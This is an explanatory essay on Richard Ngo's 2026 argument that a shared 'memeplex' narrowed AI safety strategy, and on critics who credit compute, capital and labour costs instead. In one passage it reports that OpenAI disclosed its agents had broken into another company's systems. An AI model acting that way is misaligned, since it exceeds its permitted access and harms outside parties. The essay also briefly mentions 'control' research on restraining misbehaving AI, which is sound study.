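# Is concern about AGI a social contagion? The "memeplex" explanation and its critics

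## The dispute and the terms it uses

The memeplex explanation of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI) holds that the AI safety community's shared ideas and rewards help explain how people think about advanced AI and what they try to do about it. Richard Ngo, who had worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, put it forward in a June 2026 post. He wrote that the community had built a "memeplex", a set of ideas that spread together because each makes people more likely to adopt and keep the others. In his account, this memeplex rewards people for taking AGI seriously and narrows their strategies to controlling it. Others reply that AI would have moved towards the same point without that community because of structural drivers, meaning causes of AI progress that would operate whatever the community believed. These include computing power, capital, expected profit, military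 demand and the price of labour.

Ngo accepts that AI will become far more capable and that keeping it to human purposes is a real problem. This separates him from critics who give a social account of the worry in order to dismiss it. The best known of these is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, cites his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" for the view that fears of existential risk are overblown. The essay also likens the people who hold those fears to a cult.

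### The community, the companies and Ngo

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders, forums and company staff that works on risks from advanced AI. It grew out of two movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists gathered in the late 2000s around blogs, especially LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and tried to reason more carefully about large and strange questions. Effective altruists look for the places where money and working hours do the most good, and many came to think AI was one of those places. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the theory of safe AI, and a foundation, Open Philanthropy, later provided funding on a much larger scale. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment-focused safety research at $336 million.

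The AI safety community has no membership list, so it is hard to say what "the community" caused. Dario Amodei is one example. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo's history of the field, describes him as lead author of an early paper on AI safety and later as the leader of the scaling-up of GPT-3 at OpenAI. A historian who counts Amodei as part of industry will find the safety community much less responsible for the race than one who counts him as part of that community.

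An AGI company is a company whose stated aim is to build AGI. The main ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. In the AXRP podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo discussed other signs of generality, such as learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations or acting coherently over weeks and months. A system could pass one of these tests years before another. The loose definition is part of the dispute, because a plan that depends on the arrival of AGI needs AGI to arrive at some identifiable time.

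Ngo has worked among these people throughout his career. The Org's profile *Richard Ngo* lists an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, two years as a research engineer at DeepMind, and a post at OpenAI from September 2021. He worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Richard Ngo*. He also designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers to the field. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he told colleagues when he resigned from OpenAI in November 2024 that, after the events of the previous year, he found it harder to believe his work there would do lasting good.

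Ngo stayed in the field. In the summer of 2026 he accepted a post at a research organisation called Resolution, working on agent foundations, which attempts to develop a mathematical theory of what an agent is. He wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution then withdrew the offer because it feared his publicly expressed political opinions would make it harder to hire others. He also wrote there that the alignment community "keeps failing to achieve its goals" and often adopts strategies that backfire. He saw much of what he describes, and he has some reason to be disappointed in it.

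### Alignment, capabilities and "pessimization"

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their makers or users intend, while capabilities research aims to make them able to do more. According to Ngo, the community's plan for years was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so that methods of control would be ready before the systems that needed them.

The plan depends on telling alignment and capabilities apart, which is difficult. A chess program that wins more games is more capable, and it also does more of what its programmer intends, as a forum post called *Alignment and capabilities* points out. The post also cites a 2018 experiment by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI, in which "debate", a method meant to help align AI with human goals, also raised accuracy at classifying images. Ngo, in *Defining alignment research* (2024), argued that alignment and capability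 are primarily properties of AI systems, and that the terms apply to research only in a confused way. One can ask whether a finished system does what people want, but asking which property a line of research will advance calls for a forecast, and the answer may well be both. Blurring the line makes it easier to accuse alignment researchers of having advanced capabilities, but harder to measure how far they did, since nobody can say clearly which share of their work to count.

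Ngo calls what he thinks went wrong "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goal. In a comment under an earlier post in the *What just happened?* series, he explained that the word, like "optimizing", refers to pressure in a direction. He does not mean that the community brought about the worst possible result.

Critics doubt that "pessimization" explains anything. *Pessimization is just ordinary failure*, a LessWrong post, argues that ordinary causes account for most of Ngo's examples and that it is more useful to study those causes directly. A commenter on the retrospective proposed one such cause, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while systems were weak. If so, a sincere and competent group could have ended up with the same lopsided record. This is a good objection to treating pessimization as a diagnosis of bad reasoning,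 but the term can still describe what happened, since a group can move away from its goal for ordinary reasons.

An AGI-centred strategy assumes that the future depends on who builds or governs AGI, and so puts influence over AGI's development ahead of everything else. Examples include joining an AGI company to steer it and pressing a government to take charge of the leading project. Hardening hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attack is not an AGI-centred strategy, because it is about as useful no matter who builds the attacker's tools. Much of the appeal of AGI-centred strategies comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a better one. If this process is fast enough, whoever controls the first system to begin it might gain a lead that nobody else can close.

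### Memes and their critics

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of cultural transmission, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. Natural selection requires things that copy themselves, variation among the copies, and differences in how many further copies each variant leaves. Genes meet those conditions, and Dawkins proposed that items of culture do too. On this view, an idea may become common because something about it leads people to pass it on, whether or not it is true or benefits the people who hold it.

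In *The Meme Machine* (1999), the psychologist Susan Blackmore made "memeplex" the standard name for a group of ideas that spread better together than they would alone. In Dawkins's religious example, the threat of hell gives a believer a reason to keep believing in God, and praise for faith discourages the believer from testing either idea. A memeplex about AGI would work in a similar way. The belief that AGI is near makes work on it seem urgent, and a circle of friends who honour those who saw it coming makes the belief pleasant to hold.

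Memetics, the attempt to turn this idea into a science, did not prosper, and its own journal stopped publishing in 2005. One problem was deciding what counts as a single meme. Dawkins allowed that a whole symphony might be a meme, or just one phrase of it if people remember and whistle that phrase by itself. Blackmore answered that biologists also divide up genes in different ways for different purposes. They do, but they can point to a sequence of DNA, and memetics has no equivalent.

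Fitness was also hard to define for memes. Biologists can often predict which variant will leave more offspring, such as animals with thicker coats in a cold climate. Memeticists never found a comparable measure of an idea's fitness that was independent of how well it spread, so saying that an idea spread because it was fit is nearly circular.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber questioned the claim that ideas spread by copying. For one thing to be a copy of another, he argued, the resemblance has to come from the original. But people rebuild much of what they learn from each other, using a hint and what they already know. In an example close to Sperber's own, a row of people each redraw the previous person's drawing. A meaningless scribble becomes unrecognisable after a few turns, but a five-pointed star survives because everyone recognises it and draws a star, correcting the previous person's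 slips.

This objection bears more directly on AGI than the other two. If ten engineers hear a colleague say that AI may soon be dangerous, and all ten come to agree, their beliefs may be alike because of what the colleague said, or because they all have the same training and have watched the same systems improve.

Ngo uses the word "memeplex" loosely. In this sense, it still implies that certain beliefs, rewards and loyalties come as a package, that the parts reinforce each other, and that success in recruiting is therefore poor evidence that the package is true. These are ordinary sociological claims that need no theory of replicators. They can be checked by looking at who joined, what they gained by it, and which plans they refused to consider. But the loose sense cannot single out the AI safety community. The "effective accelerationists" in KBIA's guide, who want AI development to go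 faster, also have a shared creed and a label, "e/acc".

### Contagion and hyperstition

Social contagion occurs when contact with people who have a belief or behaviour causes others to adopt it. A cluster of friends who all worry about AI is not enough to show contagion, because homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate, would produce the same cluster. The definition is broader than the medical metaphor suggests, since it includes being persuaded by a friend's good argument. Claiming that contagion discredits a belief therefore requires a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because its cause is unrelated to whether it is true.

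The term "hyperstition" comes from the circle around the philosopher Nick Land at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. It means an idea that helps make itself true once people believe it. An older example is the bank run, in which depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. In the case of AI, the idea is that investors who believe AGI is near will fund the chips and researchers that bring it nearer. A hyperstition may come true, so calling belief in AGI one is no reason to expect that AGI won't come.

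### Three claims in one phrase

People who describe Ngo's argument as a theory of "psychological contagion" run together three claims:

(a) People worry about advanced AI because others do.

(b) AGI-centred strategies dominate because of identity and narrative.

(c) The race to AGI exists because of the community.

Each can be true while the other two are false. Recent events in the United States illustrate this for (a), the claim about worry. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the salience of AI to American voters rose as much in one week as in the whole year before. Suppose that many of those voters grew worried because the people around them were. They have no plan for controlling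 AGI, and the race was under way long before they noticed it, so (a) would hold without (b) or (c). But voters also had a reason to worry that didn't depend on other people, because OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Coxon's own case also counts against contagion. He told NPR, in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), that his concern came from seeing first-hand how fast the systems were improving, though he spent his days among worried colleagues and may not be the best judge of that.

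Ngo himself provides a small piece of evidence about strategy. While writing his history of the field, he reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few before ChatGPT to discuss the community's reluctance to criticise AGI companies, and discovered that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of the community alienating OpenAI. In a whole field of such people, each could have come to the worry through sound evidence, and profit could drive the race, while loyalty and the wish to stay close to important events limited everyone's plans to working inside the companies. In that case, (b) would be true and the other two would be false.

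The community could also have caused the race even if its beliefs were sound and its plans were broad. The commenter who thought capabilities were easier to advance added that drawing attention to the importance of AGI will inevitably lead some people to race towards it. For example, a founder might read a careful argument that AGI would be enormously powerful and dangerous, believe the part about power, and raise money to build it. The people who made the argument would still have set off the race, even if they had reached it by honest work and were pursuing a dozen different remedies.

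Ngo asserts (b) and part of (c). In his August history, he gives alignment researchers a "major role" in advancing the frontier of AI over the past decade, but he doesn't say there would have been no race without them. He also declines to say with confidence that the acceleration was bad for the world. On (a), "contagion" is a reader's label for the image of infection in his June post, and his argument doesn't require the worry to be baseless or borrowed from others. He describes alignment researchers as more earnest about their effect on the world than any other group of their size.

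The structural reply addresses (c). If cheap computing and the hope of profit would have produced the race anyway, the community did not cause it. But this does not explain why a graduate who is worried about AGI, and could be useful in several ways, should take a job at a company trying to build it.

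## Ngo's case that a shared narrative narrowed AI safety

In his June 2026 post Ngo described a loop, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In the AI safety community, taking AGI seriously becomes the mark of a good person.
2. People who join on those terms spread the idea to others.
3. Their imagination narrows to a single prize, the "one ring" of controlling recursive self-improvement.
4. Members build things that recruit still more people. Ngo names ChatGPT and the METR graph, a chart by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person.
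5. Because the deadline seems near, members feel excused from rethinking the plan.

In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its wearer power over everyone else and corrupts even people who mean to use it well, so the wisest characters refuse to take it. The comparison suggests that safety researchers have focused on who should wear the ring rather than whether anyone should.

Ngo's complaint is that newcomers to AI safety find a community with one dominant picture of what there is to do. The worry about AGI may still be well founded at every step. Much of the supporting detail comes from *What just happened?*, his history of the field.

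### Recruits and their plans

The first instalment of that history covers how the community won people over. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a critical reply on LessWrong, quotes the main passage, in which Ngo writes that rationalists treated informal, abstract arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were. He blames a strong emotional attachment to "saving the world" and a theory of knowledge that claimed to improve on ordinary science. In his view, rationalists spent too much of their effort on converting sceptics when they could have been sharpening their ideas about AGI.

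Whether taking AGI seriously earned people respect depended on where they worked. Ngo recalls that two DeepMind teams stood out in 2018 for how seriously they took AGI, one working on its safety and one trying to build it. Both had trouble hiring as a result, and some of his friends there nicknamed the team building AGI the "danger team". Researchers who joined either team probably lost some standing among colleagues, even if they gained some among rationalists. Social reward therefore explains the later recruits better than the first ones. Ngo seems to agree about OpenAI, since he expects that most people who joined before him cared less about prestige than he did.

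The narrowing of plans started much earlier. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a "first-mover effect", in which the fate of life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself. If he was right, hardly anything matters as much as making that first mind a good one. As Ngo understands it, MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, used the claim that ordinary AI probably couldn't be aligned to justify trying to build AGI itself. As late as 2017, according to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Yudkowsky said that such a plan would require trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares.

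This history partly supports Ngo's case. People with little money or influence, by the standards of an AGI company, were already intent on controlling the decisive moment, so the story does seem to have come before the careers. But the history also weakens his case, because it makes salaries and prestige a poor explanation of where the story came from. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, drew a different lesson from MIRI's plan, arguing in comments on the first instalment that humans are very bad at strategy and philosophy and that MIRI was no exception.

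Ngo also cites a recent example, AI 2040, a scenario and policy plan from a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and later warned the public about it. Ngo objects that the group takes an eventual race between the United States and China as given and looks for ways to make it safer. In Ngo's view, this makes racing seem like the default and not racing seem naive, so the plan mentions only in passing that the two countries might trust each other to act sensibly. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* replies that the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they signed the treaty of 1963. It also points to a version of the AI 2040 plan in which America regulates its own companies first and other countries may follow. So the group did imagine the alternative but ranked it low, perhaps mistakenly.

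In the comments under his August post, Ngo made a stronger claim about Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley for people in AI safety. He said nobody had the psychological capacity to turn even that group towards a weird and risky plan, such as an all-out campaign for a pause in AI development. One commenter disagreed, writing that if Kokotajlo thought he should fund such a campaign and hold a placard outside the AGI companies' offices, he would do it and lobby others to join him, and that six to ten other people there with similar influence would do the same. Another said Constellation would be a good place to get useful reactions to a really strange idea. All of them were guessing how people would behave in a situation that hasn't come up.

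The commenter who brought up Kokotajlo had another explanation for the narrowing, one that requires hardly anyone to be chasing prestige. The commenter suggested that AI safety has no leader, so junior people copy the most respected researchers. The example was "control", research on keeping AI systems in check even if they are trying to misbehave. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, took it up for reasons that depended on its own abilities and the situation at the time. Many junior researchers followed without knowing those reasons and, in the commenter's opinion, partly wasted their time. Small grants and training programmes made this worse by pushing newcomers to start experiments by the third day, when six weeks of reading might have served them better.

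Of the mechanisms in this dispute, this one is closest to the copying Dawkins had in mind, because the juniors adopt the plan without the reasons for it. The remedy also depends on the mechanism, since the field needs more courage if people pursue the wrong plans for status, but better teaching and perhaps someone in charge if they pursue them because nobody explained the reasoning.

Ngo most wants people to resist the part of the loop that involves near deadlines. He suggests that, for many, the first step towards thinking clearly about what went wrong is to panic less about short timelines. He remembers Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, giving a 2019 presentation that put AGI about six years away. Ngo credits Leike with seeing that AI would move faster than almost anyone thought, but adds that Leike and Amodei expected AGI to exist by now. When a deadline passes, people can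 replace it with another a few years later, so they always have an excuse not to rethink.

Urgency doesn't have to have this effect. A short deadline also makes a bad plan more harmful, which is a reason to review it. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check, wrote one of the replies to Ngo's August post. The reply listed vast disagreements with him, but also points that would lead the writer to substantially rethink their career if Ngo backed them with a compelling and more detailed analysis. Such an offer is easy to make, but it came from the kind of person who, on Ngo's theory, should have been least willing to make it.

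### A "fake" field and its exceptions

In May 2026, a month before the memeplex post, Ngo called the field "fake". He made the charge more precise in his August history, writing that no widely held definition of "alignment research" still identifies work that is robustly good for the world, and that the term "AI safety" is mainly useful for describing a social cluster. On this reading, the field is fake in the sense that people gain trust and money by using its name, but the name no longer indicates what kind of work they do.

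Ngo thinks some good work goes on under a bad label. He says most of the intellectual progress on alignment comes from people close to the alignment community, though the best of them have kept their distance from it. He criticises Anthropic heavily but praises the early work of Chris Olah's team there, which tried to find out what the inner parts of a neural network do. He also doesn't think alignment researchers are unusually unethical. He knows of no community of similar size that could hold this much power without being corrupt, although many have been wise enough not to acquire it.

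The people Ngo exempts have mostly given something up or stood up to someone powerful. MIRI kept its research private by default because it worried about speeding up AI. As Ngo understands it, an independent researcher known as Janus knew more than a year before most people that language models do better when they write out their reasoning, and didn't publicise this. He also mentions Kokotajlo's conduct at OpenAI, an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and the campaigners who want to pause or stop AI. He admires the campaigners' courage but doubts their politics, because he thinks they can't reliably tell which of their proposals would concentrate power in a dictator's hands.

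These exceptions limit how far the narrowing can have gone. Pause campaigners belong to the same broad community and read many of the same writers. Yudkowsky did more than anyone to spread the idea of a decisive first mover, and he later called for a halt. Believing that everything depends on one moment evidently doesn't determine what a person will do about it, so something else must have led many who shared that belief into the AGI companies. According to Ngo, they had learned a way of arguing that could justify joining them.

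### Marginal impact and the stock bubble

According to *What just happened?*, as effective altruists entered the field, it became more common to argue from marginal impact, the difference between what will happen if one acts and what would happen if one didn't. MIRI had treated advancing alignment faster than capabilities as a background consideration. Effective altruists were used to justifying work fairly directly by its consequences, and they relied on this consideration much more heavily.

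Half of that comparison is about a world that nobody will ever observe. Anyone can think of many ways the future might go, or the past might have gone without them, and Ngo argues that this makes self-deception easy. Consider a researcher with an offer from an AGI company. She can tell herself that the company will otherwise hire someone more careless, that she'll learn things that will be useful later, and that better products will make governments pay attention sooner. Any of these might be true. But if she wants the job, she will find such arguments more readily than arguments against taking it, and she can do so without telling herself anything she knows to be false.

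Ngo thinks the wish to have an impact does as much damage here as greed. Many people in the field, he writes, want to pull some lever that feels important. They may feel they need to affect the world, fear that they won't live up to their potential, or simply be drawn to the money, prestige and access to power that tend to come with the big levers. He distrusts, among other arguments, the researcher Carl Shulman's case against pausing AI now. Shulman argues that society's willingness to pause will be worth more at a later and more dangerous stage, so using it early could waste it. This may be correct, but people could make the same argument every year.

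Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, described the discomfort when he explained his move to a British government institute. He wrote that safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress, and that he had hoped the benefit would outweigh the risk. He still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

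Ngo's first instalment calls one version of this reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone decides that an outcome is so nearly inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and so becomes a significant force pushing the world towards it. The mistake is easiest to see when several people make it. Suppose three teams could each build a product that would speed up AI. Each reasons that the other two would build it anyway, and concludes that its own work won't affect the speed of AI. All three go ahead, and the product gets built even though each team believes it made no difference.

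Ngo believes something close to this happened with ChatGPT. He expects that the people who launched it told themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't. But he says the main candidates for "someone else" were also researchers with a professed interest in alignment, who were excusing themselves in the same way. A commenter on his post compared the reasoning to "accounting fraud", in which people take credit for the good effects of their work but treat the bad effects as bound to happen anyway. Another commenter thought this ungenerous and argued that even a company that refused to race commercially would have to keep up with the most advanced systems to have any effect on safety. This commenter assumes that influence over safety belongs to whoever has the best model, which is one of the points in dispute.

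The example of the three teams has an obvious weakness. If there is a fourth team that cares only about profit, "someone else would do it" may be true. Ngo grants part of this. He rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks she doesn't take the falling cost of computing seriously enough. He promised to address the idea that "someone else will do it" in his next instalment. His claim that the community accelerated AI depends on whether someone else would have done it anyway, but his argument about rationalization doesn't, because a person can seize on a true excuse for bad reasons.

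Ngo trusts almost nobody with arguments of this kind, himself included, and explains why by comparing them to timing a stock-market bubble. If a fund manager says the market is in a bubble, and offers to invest a client's money while prices are rising and sell before they fall, the client should be very sceptical. The right moment to sell depends on when everyone else sells, and everyone else is trying to guess the same thing. Meanwhile, the client's money makes the bubble bigger. Likewise, a researcher who joins the race to steer it later has to predict what rivals, colleagues and governments will do, while they respond to what the researcher's own company is doing.

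The analogy captures how hard the forecast is, but it understates what may be lost by staying out. An investor who avoids a bubble gives up some profit, while a safety researcher who avoids the AGI companies may also leave those companies' systems less safe, if the work would have helped. Ngo accepts that his approach may forgo some benefits, but thinks it is worthwhile because people who follow it become easier to trust.

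The approach is to choose as though choosing for many people at once, and he gives several reasons for it. Others copy what a respected person does, or take it as permission. People who think alike tend to reach the same decision even if they don't copy each other. Underestimating one's influence is also worse than overestimating it, because a person with more influence than he thinks is doing more harm, or more good, than he realises. If any of the three teams had asked what all three should do, it could not have relied on the other two.

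Ngo also wants people to state publicly the beliefs a decision depends on, and to say so when events disprove those beliefs or they change their minds. He argues that if Amodei had publicly said he intended Anthropic not to push capabilities forward, staff and outsiders could have held him to it. In August, Ngo noted that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's change of course. Coxon publicly resigned within weeks, though his complaint was broader.

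Readers of the first instalment asked how far to take its argument. One agreed that AI safety people had gone down the slippery slope too often, but wondered whether avoiding it meant refusing to use ChatGPT or even to talk about superintelligence. A second answered that a five-year-old could settle most such questions, because the rules are to say true things, not to hide your views for strategic reasons, and not to accelerate capabilities. A third doubted that fixed principles protect against self-deception any better than calculations do, since people can pick the principle that suits them or reinterpret the one they have. Most people agree that integrity matters but disagree about whether it forbids only lying or also leaving a false impression.

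Another participant in the discussion gave the best answer. Evidence about consequences changes all the time, so a self-serving change of mind about them can pass for an honest one. But once a community has settled on a rule, a member who drops it has to do so in front of the others. This is an argument for shared rules, and it only works if members are willing to object when someone breaks one.

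### Flinching from the powerful

Ngo thinks they weren't willing. Rationalist etiquette is to treat disagreement as honest error and to be charitable about motives. This etiquette, along with what he calls an extreme fear of criticising powerful people in public, kept the community from ever openly agreeing on who was fooling themselves and who was lying. Many people may have privately doubted the same person without knowing that others did too. He uses "pragmatic alignment" to mean the whole circle of people who made or accepted arguments from consequences while committing themselves to almost never calling out misuse of those arguments.

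Ngo describes how this feels from the inside using three types borrowed from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra: saints, sycophants and schemers. He treats them as points on a scale from full sincerity to full scheming. Sycophants seek short-term approval. Ngo thinks people do this by flinching, or turning their minds away from thoughts that would mean criticising, contradicting or feeling cynical about someone powerful.

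Ngo's main example is himself. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argue that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden leap later on. Ngo now says he flinched away from the possibility of no longer taking Altman's claims at face value. He gave up the belief only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power that the argument had treated as a danger. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The factory plan does conflict with the argument, but Altman could have changed his mind in between.

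Silence could mislead people outside a company as well. Paul Christiano, whose writing did much to turn alignment researchers towards practical work with existing methods, joined OpenAI, and Ngo can't find any public criticism he made of the company at that time. Christiano was known for careful thought and accurate predictions, so, according to Ngo, others took his presence as a point in favour of OpenAI's strategy, and he didn't correct them. Ngo says he and most of the other alignment researchers there did no better.

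Ngo's account of his own motives is more reliable than his account of other people's. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, an admission that doesn't obviously benefit him. He has to infer other people's motives, and he says he no longer treats their stated reasons as authoritative. This approach has failed at least once. He accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back an important paper on how AI improves with scale, then withdrew the accusation when he received more evidence.

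Another of Ngo's inferences also looks weak. Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Yet alignment researchers at all three AGI companies built larger language models and then trained them by reinforcement learning on human feedback, which Ngo calls significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But adjusting a chatbot according to people's ratings differs greatly from training an agent by trial and error in a simulated world, and someone could sincerely fear the second while accepting the first. Ngo himself says it is hard to know what led any given person to endorse an argument. He also has a personal stake in the conclusion, since he admits to having been a sycophant at OpenAI and lost a job offer in the field in 2026.

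He believes the field is now repeating itself. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of four current mistakes:

- trying to get the US government to take AGI much more seriously
- doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building automated alignment researchers
- trusting Anthropic too much, as the field once trusted OpenAI
- giving up clear thinking about politics for the sake of conformity

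The critic sympathises with Ngo about automated researchers and political conformity, but thinks he is probably wrong about the government, because state power is one of the few ways to restrain a company such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, that shows little interest in safety. The critic also thinks trusting Anthropic too much would be a mistake if there were another plan, but reports finding none. Ngo could take that as evidence of a narrowed imagination, though it could equally mean that people have looked and there is nothing better.

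The same reply questions whether courage would have changed much. It cites Linda Linsefors, another participant in these debates, who summarises Ngo's view as the claim that people do the wrong thing because they underestimate their own power. Before accepting this, the reply argues, one has to rule out that too few people held the right values in the first place. If winning a fight inside an AI company takes half the staff and only 5 per cent share the concern, speaking up will fail, and the time would be better spent winning over new recruits. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman, much of the staff sided with him.

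This is a serious problem for a programme based on holding leaders to account, but the recommended solution is more recruitment, which is where Ngo's loop begins. The critic even writes of "infecting" recruits with the right outlook and says that the prominent AI scientist Yann LeCun stayed "uninfected". The critic does not intend this as an insult, so people inside the community can evidently use the language of contagion for beliefs they consider true.

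### What restraint costs

The most thorough discussion of Ngo's remedy took place under his August post. Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague started it. He had remarked in 2023 that the memeplexes about doom and the race reinforce each other. This could happen because warnings about AI's power can attract founders as well as critics, and each new competitor gives people who fear disaster more to fear.

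Kulveit objected that Ngo underestimates how hard his advice is to follow, because nobody gets credit for what they refrain from doing. At a retreat in early 2023, ACS spent a good deal of time discussing ways to make language models more capable, such as giving a model space to write down its thoughts and building software around it to help it carry out tasks. These looked like easy gains to the group's members, but they published nothing about them and went back to theoretical work. Kulveit thinks that if ACS had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money.

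He then turned to Kokotajlo, whom Ngo had held up as a model of integrity. Kokotajlo's warnings carried weight because he had worked at OpenAI. By Ngo's principles, if Kokotajlo had had even more integrity and foresight, he would never have joined. Hardly anyone would have noticed him, and Ngo would not have been using him as an example. If the community learns integrity from its famous cases, it may be learning that people should join such companies before objecting to them.

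John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works largely outside the big organisations, agreed with the facts but objected to the tone. He wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but that he wants to stay alive much more than he wants the money. In his view, turning down such work won't feel like a sacrifice to someone who keeps in mind that it may bring forward the deaths of everyone they love. He accepted that a risky trade sometimes makes sense, but thought that a person who starts to weigh it up without first feeling the obvious horror is probably looking for an excuse.

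Kulveit answered that most people can't keep this up. Their beliefs shift until the rewarding job looks harmless or even helpful, without their ever deciding to help kill everyone for money. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. The few who do resist often manage it by letting the fear of doom overrule every other motive. Kulveit compared them to people who avoid sex because they don't want to burn in hell. He considered this state of mind unhealthy and a poor basis for conceptual research, and would rather see a field in which doing the right thing is also rewarded.

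Wentworth granted that this describes most people. His own defence is a mental alarm that goes off whenever he notices the pull of status, because he believes conventional status-seeking mostly rewards conformity and leaves people with less power in the long run. He thought the habit seemed teachable, but that people seem to have to learn it through hard experience.

Ngo accepts most of Kulveit's claims but disputes what follows from them. He is writing for people who could already do roughly what Wentworth describes, or nearly could, and who might go either way depending on the ideas they meet. He isn't trying to move the average member of the alignment community. He thinks a few leaders who do it very well would make it easier for everyone else. He expects groups that honour people for turning down jobs or not publishing results to be far more effective in the long run, even if they have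 to stay small and exclude those who can't make those sacrifices. He points out that the early rationalists were few and that their influence grew very fast.

Giving credit for restraint is hard because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. One commenter suggested that researchers could publish a coded fingerprint of an idea and reveal the idea once somebody else had found it. Another had considered this but gave up, because proving that one had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments, all for something one doesn't intend to use. A third proposed counting harmful work against people instead of crediting restraint. Kulveit reported that his group's funding had improved since 2026 and that it was growing reasonably fast, but he didn't think this changed the argument.

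Others argued that if integrity is this hard to maintain, a large community can sustain it only with institutions that reward it, and they were surprised that Ngo didn't name this as a further problem to solve. Ngo replied that small groups could work out how to stay healthy as they grew. This answer is weak, because the early rationalists are his example of a small group that grew fast, and most of his history concerns what went wrong afterwards.

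Ngo did volunteer two facts that favour Kulveit. He said the writer Ben Hoffman was basically the person the community had needed, because he criticised it early and without first becoming powerful, but the wider community has paid him little attention. Ngo also recommends integrity while having money and prestige that came from OpenAI, and he agreed that this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice. He found it hard to see how his younger self would have got past his blind spots without the money and without watching a prestigious institution fail up close. For people who have neither, he recommends meditation-style workshops, body work and similar practices, which he says played a big role for him.

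## The case that compute, capital, military demand and labour costs drive AI

A company can want better AI without fearing AGI or even believing in it. Advertisers pay for software that predicts what people will click on, armies want machines that can search through hours of drone footage, and employers want to spend less on wages. As computing gets cheaper, they can all afford more of the AI they already wanted. If these structural drivers are strong enough, powerful AI would still have arrived without the AI safety community, perhaps a little later.

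The fullest statement of this view is *The future of AI is already written* (2025) by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can delay it, but it will reach the valley floor. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now, because physics limits what can work and those who turn down a useful technology fall behind those who adopt it. They published the essay eight months before Ngo's memeplex post, so they were not replying to him, but their argument counts against blaming the race on any one group.

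Some readers of Ngo's August post applied the same reasoning to his own field. One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that if, fifteen years ago, everyone worried about AI had given up any work that might speed it up, Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and many university researchers would have carried on. Progress would then have been slower and less focused, the commenter argued, but would still have come. Another reader thought that organisations with no link to the community were already scaling up in 2012, and that the community brought progress forward by two to four years at most.

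### Simultaneous invention and its limits

Barnett and colleagues describe technology as a tree that people discover rather than design. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, several people often take the next step at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to smelt aluminium by passing a current through molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that such "multiples" are the normal case in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining.

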